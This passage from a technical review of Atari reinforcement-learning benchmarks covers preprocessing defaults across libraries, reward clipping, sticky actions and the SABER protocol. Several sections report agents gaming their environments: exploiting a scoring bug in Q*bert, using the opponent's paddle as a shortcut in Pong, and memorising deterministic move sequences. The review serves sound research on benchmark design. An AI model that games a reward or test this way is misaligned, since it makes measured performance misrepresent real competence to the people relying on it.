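Altered games can also reveal odd behaviour that the test can't detect. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its position shows roughly where the ball is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

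In HackAtari's altered version of Pong, the opponent stays still after returning the ball. A PPO agent trained on the original game scored 16.0 in the original and −12.6 in the altered version. An agent trained on the altered version scored 18.1, so PPO could learn to play without using the opponent's movement as a clue. Reward clipping can't explain the first agent's reliance on that clue, because every reward in Pong is already 1 or −1. As long as the opponent moves normally, this shortcut earns a high score and a high training objective.

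Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of agent on altered versions of 17 games, and all of them scored much lower overall. The results show how agents cope when a game changes after training, but not which training setting caused a behaviour, because the study didn't compare agents trained with and without each setting.

Delfosse and colleagues warn in the JAXtari paper that some alterations change a game's objective, difficulty or best policy. For example, the safe version of Kangaroo has no monkeys, which makes the climb easier but also removes the points for punching them.

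### Which cases have an ablation behind them

The evidence for these explanations varies a lot. Only the Ms. Pac-Man explanation is based on a comparison of agents trained with and without clipping, and other parts of their training also differed.

| Behaviour | Most likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man | Clipping changed the goal | Comparison of a clipped and an unclipped agent |
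| Avoiding strikes in Bowling | Unclear | Researchers' reading |
| Staying on the first level in Kangaroo | Failed exploration or a faulty score | Altered game and added rewards, but no clipping ablation |
| Loops in Bank Heist, Elevator Action, Krull and Tutankham | Clipping or failed learning | Researchers' reading |
| Doing nothing in Tennis and Pitfall | Failed exploration | Researchers' reading and scores of 0 |
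| Exploiting the bug in Q\*bert | Faulty score | Training without clipping or life-loss termination |
| Following the opponent's paddle in Pong | A clue in the game | Altered game, with agents trained on both versions |

### Why switching a setting off is an imperfect test

If an odd behaviour disappears when the agent is retrained without reward clipping, clipping still may not be the cause, because removing it also changes how well the network learns. In the multi-task experiment by Hessel and colleagues, removing clipping alone left the agent at the level of random play. An agent that has learned almost nothing won't loop in Bank Heist, whether or not clipping caused the loop.

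The result is also hard to interpret if the loop remains after clipping is turned off, because the raw rewards may have made training too unstable for the agent to learn the better policy. Replacing clipping with Pop-Art helps keep the updates at a workable size, but it changes the learning algorithm as well as the goal.

The same problem arises with life-loss termination, frame skipping and the episode cap, because changing any of them also affects how the agent learns or explores.

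To separate a changed goal from failed exploration, a researcher could train a network to imitate recordings of good play in Bank Heist and then continue training with the usual settings. If the agent kept playing well, the original agent had probably never found that way of playing. If it returned to the loop, the training objective might favour the loop, but unstable learning could also have destroyed the better policy. Calculating both sums from recordings of the two policies would help tell these explanations apart.

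## How the settings spread and made published scores hard to compare

Most researchers who train Atari agents import the preprocessing from a library and often keep its defaults. These defaults differ between libraries, and well-known papers also tested their agents under different conditions, so two scores for the same game can come from different tasks.

### From DQN's code into the libraries

DeepMind's 2015 settings reached many researchers through OpenAI Baselines, a collection of reference implementations with separate wrappers for no-op starts, life loss, frame skipping and the other steps. Programmers of later libraries copied these wrappers, sometimes along with the comments. In the documentation for Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of learning algorithms, *Atari Wrappers* explains that DeepMind used life-loss termination for DQN "since it helps value estimation". EnvPool gives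 the same reason in almost the same words and runs its wrappers in the same order as OpenAI Baselines. OpenRL's *atari wrappers*, from another training library, contains a comment also found in Stable-Baselines3: "the learner need not know about any of this behind-the-scenes". Castro notes that CleanRL, which puts each algorithm in a single file, takes its wrappers from Stable-Baselines3.

Agreement between these libraries is therefore weak evidence that a setting is a good one. They may all have inherited the same decision.

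Gym put some of the settings into the names of the games. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the ALE and Gym's successor Gymnasium, lists these versions of Breakout:

| Name | Frames per action | Probability of a sticky action |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout-v0 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 0.25 |
| BreakoutNoFrameskip-v0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Breakout-v4 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 0 |
| BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 0 |
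| ALE/Breakout-v5 | 4 | 0.25 |

According to Gym's documentation, version 5 follows the practices that Machado and colleagues proposed, and users should move to it, but many libraries didn't. Stable-Baselines3's wrapper is meant only for the NoFrameskip-v4 games. EnvPool uses the new style of game names but keeps the old settings, so Breakout-v5 has no sticky actions in EnvPool and a 25% probability of them in the ALE.

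Gymnasium also has its own preprocessing wrapper, introduced in Gym version 0.12.2. Its programmers say it implements the guidelines of Machado and colleagues. It stops with an error if the game already skips frames, which prevents an accidental skip of 16 frames. Stable-Baselines3 relies instead on a warning in its documentation.

### What each library does by default

The table covers the four settings and sticky actions. "Outside the wrapper" means that another part of the code sets the value. The ALE vector environment is the ALE's own software for running many copies of a game at once.

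| Library | Reward clipping | Life-loss termination | Frames per action | Episode cap | Sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium's Atari wrapper | None | Off | 4 | Outside the wrapper | Outside the wrapper |
| Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL | Sign of the reward | On | 4 | Outside the wrapper | Off |
| Dopamine | −1 to 1 | Off | 4 | Outside the wrapper | 0.25 |
| EnvPool | Off | Off | 4 | 108,000 frames | Off |
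| ALE vector environment, version 0.11 | Optional | Off | 4 | 108,000 frames | Off |

The Dopamine row combines Castro's list of defaults with unofficial notes from theovincent's *Atari of Dopamine* (2024), a programmer's guide to reproducing Dopamine's pipeline.

Castro reports that life-loss termination is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium and on in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3. The Farama Foundation's source code for the Gymnasium wrapper sets the option to false, as does a later version, *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing*. The Stable-Baselines3 documentation sets it to true.

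Castro's table looks wrong on reward clipping, however. It lists clipping as on in Gymnasium, but the wrapper's code adds up the raw points from the skipped frames and returns the total. Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* also suggests that the wrapper doesn't clip, because its example turns clipping off in the vector environment to match Gymnasium's wrapper. Castro may have had a separate clipping wrapper in mind. A researcher who trusted the table and used only the preprocessing wrapper would train on raw points, and some agents trained that way have performed at the level of random play.

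Moving an agent from Stable-Baselines3 to Gymnasium's wrapper changes the rewards and when episodes end, even if the learning algorithm stays the same. Moving from a v4 game to a v5 game also turns on sticky actions.

Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3 both have an option called `terminal_on_life_loss`, but it works differently in each. In Stable-Baselines3, a reset after a lost life performs only one no-op step, and the same game continues. In Gymnasium's wrapper, the reset function always restarts the game, so a training loop that resets after every termination sends the agent back to the opening with all its lives. Readers can't tell which of these happened if a paper reports only "life-loss termination: on".

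`max_episode_steps` is just as easy to misread. The default is 27,000 agent decisions in EnvPool and 108,000 frames in the ALE vector environment, both of which come to 30 minutes of play. Copying EnvPool's number into the ALE version would cut games to seven and a half minutes, and copying the ALE number into EnvPool would allow two hours.

The Stable-Baselines3 developers warn that their life-loss wrapper can cause confusion when researchers test agents. Suppose an agent scores 40 points on each of three lives by hitting 10-point targets, for a game score of 120. A test through the training wrapper would count each life as an episode and, with reward clipping on, give an average score of 4.

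Differences between software versions can also make scores hard to compare. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* describe the vector environment in version 0.11.0 as experimental. The next version, released in May 2025, fixed several bugs, including one in how the environment ended episodes after a lost life and another in how it ended frame skips. Agents trained on 0.11.0 with life-loss termination switched on may therefore have trained without it.

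Defaults also carry over into the agents that people share. The settings file for one agent on Hugging Face, a site that hosts trained models, lists the Stable-Baselines3 wrapper with its default options. The agent therefore trained for 10 million steps on rewards of −1, 0 and 1, and its training episodes ended whenever it lost a life.

In October 2021, programmers discussed whether Stable-Baselines3 should turn off life-loss termination by default. Lightrun's *AtariWrapper does not use recommended defaults* reproduces part of the exchange. One programmer argued that new work should use the recommended settings and mentioned that the mismatch had caused a problem with a conference paper. Another acknowledged that changing the default would make comparisons with earlier work less fair. The option is still on by default. Both concerns are reasonable, and they explain why a default can stay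 in place despite a recommendation against it.

### What well-known papers used

The landmark papers differ in much the same way as the libraries. The table lists what is known about their training rewards and other settings that affect comparisons.

| Work | Reward used for learning | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | Clipped | Lost lives end training episodes; 4 frames per action; five-minute test games; random no-op starts |
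| Double DQN, as van Hasselt and colleagues compared it (2016) | Clipped | Test games of up to 30 minutes |
| Rainbow (2018) | Clipped | Lost lives end training episodes; 4 frames per action; 30-minute test games; reduced action set |
| DQN in Machado and colleagues | Clipped | Only game over ends episodes; 5 frames per action; five-minute games; sticky actions; all 18 actions |
| Rainbow in Toromanoff and colleagues | Clipped | Only game over ends episodes; 4 frames per action; three time limits; sticky actions; all 18 actions |
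| *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* (2026) | Sign only, stored in replay memory | The game itself returns unclipped points |
| *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) | Sign only | 16 frames per action |

Reward clipping is the most stable entry, and it applies even in the 2026 paper whose environment returns raw points.

Published scores for the same algorithm can differ widely. DQN averaged 168 in Breakout in the 2013 paper. Machado and colleagues ran the 2015 version with their own settings, and it averaged 75.1 after 50 million frames and 35.1 after 200 million. They had changed the frame skip, the rule for ending episodes, the action set and the randomness, and they measured scores during training. The two versions of DQN also used different networks, so nobody can tell from these figures how much any one change contributed.

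Papers mention the action set less often than other settings. For each game, the ALE can offer all 18 joystick actions or only those with distinct effects, of which Phoenix has 8. Most libraries use the reduced set by default, and Castro found that the choice can greatly affect DQN's scores. The reduced set can also differ between versions of the same library, and Toromanoff and colleagues trace a failed reproduction in Breakout to such a difference.

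The action set changes how long a stuck agent waits to launch the ball in Breakout. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, fire combined with any joystick movement works as well as fire alone. Of the 18 actions in the full set, 9 include fire, so a random choice launches the ball half the time, compared with a quarter of the time with the reduced set, and the average wait is half as long.

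Papers also differ in how they summarise training. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues tested DQN regularly during training and reported the score of the best version of the network. Machado and colleagues object that this hides unstable learning. In their own Centipede experiment, an agent based on the Sarsa algorithm averaged 15,600 points after 100 million frames and 1,189 after 200 million. For the same training runs, the best version's score would be at least 13 times the final version's. The highest of many noisy test scores also tends to overstate performance unless researchers test the chosen network again.

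### Sticky actions and the Brute

Machado and colleagues built an algorithm, the Brute, that does little but memorise moves. It stores every sequence of actions and screens it has met as a branch of a tree, along with the rewards. It then replays the best branch so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for something better. Since the same actions always have the same result, it only has to try a move once to learn what it leads to. In an earlier test under a different protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

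Sticky actions make memorised sequences unreliable. At each frame, the emulator executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent has chosen, $A_{t-1}$ is the action the emulator executed on the previous frame, and $\varsigma$ is usually 0.25. The chance that a new action starts $k$ frames late is $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$. (Machado and colleagues print this formula with $\varsigma$ and $1-\varsigma$ swapped, which contradicts their definition.) At $\varsigma = 0.25$, a new action starts immediately 75% of the time and one frame late 19% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame, which a good player would hardly notice. But the chance that 20 action changes in a row start on time is only 0.3%, so a long memorised sequence almost always goes wrong.

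As with frame counts, the unit matters. If code applied the same 25% to each four-frame decision instead of each frame, the average delay would be 1.3 frames, four times as long.

Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, DQN and Sarsa on five games with and without sticky actions. Their Sarsa agent estimated values as a linear function of hand-designed screen features. The table gives the average score over the last 100 episodes in 50 million frames of training.

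| Game | Brute, none | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, none | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, none | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

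Without sticky actions, the Brute had the highest score in Asterix and Space Invaders, although it never learned to react to the screen in general. With sticky actions, it lost between 62% and 96% of its score in the four games where it had scored well enough to measure, while DQN's scores barely changed.

Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially hurt only the Brute. This slightly understates the effect, because Sarsa's scores fell by 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders. With 24 runs per setting, those drops are too large to put down to chance. Either Sarsa had relied slightly on determinism, or sticky actions made the games somewhat harder, which the designers wanted to avoid.

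*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends sticky actions over several alternatives. Random no-op starts change only the opening, so the rest of the game stays deterministic and the Brute can still learn a sequence of actions for each opening. In Freeway, the no-ops have no effect. Starting from positions that human players had reached has the same weakness, and it also changes the possible score, because an agent that starts in the middle of a Pong match can't win all 21 points. Replacing some actions with random ones adds chance throughout the game, but a single random hop can lose a life in Q\*bert.

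Q\*bert also shows why sticky actions are less disruptive than a random delay. An agent about to land near the edge can switch to doing nothing, and the previous hop will probably stop repeating in time. With a random delay, the emulator would keep repeating the hop until the delay ended, whatever the agent did.

Sticky actions have been on by default in the ALE since version 0.5.0, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*. Several libraries override this with the defaults listed above.

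### Rainbow under stricter settings

Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow, a strong agent, with the settings Machado and colleagues recommended, and compared its scores with those in the Rainbow paper. Both sets of scores were taken after 200 million frames, with games limited to 30 minutes, on a scale where the human world record is 100%.

| | Rainbow as published | Rainbow retrained |
|---|---|---|
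| Median | 4.20% | 2.61% |
| Mean | 24.10% | 17.09% |
| Games above the world record | 2 | 1 |

Rainbow's median fell by 1.59 percentage points, more than a third. When Toromanoff and colleagues trained DQN and Rainbow under the same settings, the two agents' medians differed by 1.8 points. Changing the settings therefore moved Rainbow's median nearly as much as its six improvements over DQN did. A paper that tested a new agent under the old settings and compared it with the retrained Rainbow could report a large advance even if its algorithm were no better.

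The result doesn't show which setting caused the drop. The retrained agent faced sticky actions, received no signal for lost lives and chose among all 18 actions. Its score was an average over 100 consecutive training episodes, whereas the earlier score came from the best network found during training. Toromanoff and colleagues also wrote their own version of Rainbow, which gathers experience from many copies of the game, and ran it only once on the full set of games.

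Sticky actions hardly affected DQN in the five games above, while Castro found that life-loss termination and the action set both had large effects on it. Sticky actions are therefore less likely to be the main cause, though Rainbow may respond differently from DQN. The change in scoring probably also lowered the figure, since reporting the best network's score favours lucky peaks.

Separating the effects of the three changes to the game would require testing eight combinations of settings. Toromanoff and colleagues estimate that one full benchmark takes about a year on one graphics processor, so running each combination once would take about eight years of processor time, more than the four or so that all their experiments used. On the five games of Atari-5, the same design would take about 40 weeks. Many groups could manage that, although one run per combination would leave a lot of noise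 in the results.

### Proposed standards and what they leave open

Machado and colleagues proposed a common protocol in 2018, and Toromanoff and colleagues extended it a year later as SABER. Both protocols specify the settings researchers should use.

| Choice | Machado and colleagues | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Reward clipping | Left to the researcher | Left to the researcher |
| Lost lives | No signal to the agent | No signal to the agent |
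| Frame skip | Any, but count the skipped frames | Not fixed |
| Episode length | Not fixed; five minutes in their experiments | No cap; stop after five minutes without reward |
| Randomness | Sticky actions, probability 0.25 | The same |
| Actions | All 18 | All 18 |
| Reported score | Average of the last 100 training episodes, at several points in training | The same, at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames |
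| Reference | None fixed | Human world records |

Neither standard specifies how to treat rewards, although clipping changes the training objective more directly than anything else on the list. The omission is defensible if clipping happens only in training and everyone measures the full game score, because agents with different reward treatment are then still evaluated in the same way. Clipping is then part of the agent, like its network. Life-loss termination also applies only in training, but it gives the agent game-specific information. Frame skipping affects the test games too, yet Machado and colleagues leave it to the researcher as part of the algorithm.

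Under their protocol, researchers also tune their settings on a few training games and then test on the others, as Bellemare and colleagues had done. Otherwise an agent can become suited to the 60 or so games in the collection without becoming more general.

SABER sets a common rule for episode length and replaces the usual human reference player with human world records. On the usual scale, where the reference player's score is 100%, the world records have a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow's published median of about 200% sounds superhuman only because the reference player scored far below the best humans. Changing the reference does not affect the order of agents within a game, but it can change their order on the average over all games because it changes each game's weight.

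SABER's test games are long, and researchers who adopt it also can't compare a new agent with most published scores without retraining the older agents. The same trade-off came up in the discussion of the Stable-Baselines3 default.

Researchers also disagree about whether agents should train without randomness. Go-Explore did very well at Montezuma's Revenge after learning in a deterministic version of the game, and its creators argued for benchmarks both with and without randomness during training. Toromanoff and colleagues require the same conditions in training and testing because that is closer to realistic tasks. The choice depends on what the benchmark should measure. A researcher who can use a simulator freely has good reason to exploit its determinism, but an agent that has to learn in the real world cannot do so.

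In 2025, Castro recommended that researchers describe how their code defines the task, state their discount factors and training length, and tune on different games from those they use for comparison. He also recommended looking at individual games instead of averages and choosing well-understood benchmarks. He deliberately prescribed no values for the settings. In practice, following his recommendations means publishing the code, library versions and every hyperparameter.

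He supports the advice on averages by comparing DQN and Rainbow on different sets of games, with five runs each. Which agent ranked higher depended on the set. Training lengths in the papers he lists range from 400,000 to 200 million frames.

Disclosure alone doesn't make old scores comparable. If one paper trained with life-loss termination and another without, readers who know this still can't tell how much it affected the scores. Castro would probably accept this, since he wants researchers to use Atari to understand algorithms rather than to rank them. For anyone who wants a ranking, fixed settings such as those of SABER are more useful. A paper can also do both by following SABER and stating everything that SABER leaves open, including the reward treatment and the frame skip.

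His own table is a fair argument for asking people to publish code and versions. It is a careful survey of defaults, yet it lists reward clipping as on in a wrapper that doesn't clip. Readers therefore learn very little from a sentence such as "we used the standard Gymnasium preprocessing".

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

None of the libraries in the table of defaults follows all three of Machado and colleagues' recommendations: no life signal, sticky actions at 25%, and the full action set. Gymnasium with a v5 game and Dopamine come closest, but both use the reduced action set, which Toromanoff and colleagues had already objected to in Dopamine in 2019. EnvPool and the ALE vector environment leave out the life signal but switch sticky actions off. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL depart from all three recommendations.

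The recent papers already discussed are also mixed. *Physical Atari* uses SABER's limit on time without reward, while *JAXtari* and the 2025 paper on macro-actions keep life-loss termination. These few papers show that the older conventions survive, but not how common they are.

*Optimistic Policy Regularization* follows neither standard, but it reports its unusual frame skip, so readers can take that into account when they compare scores.
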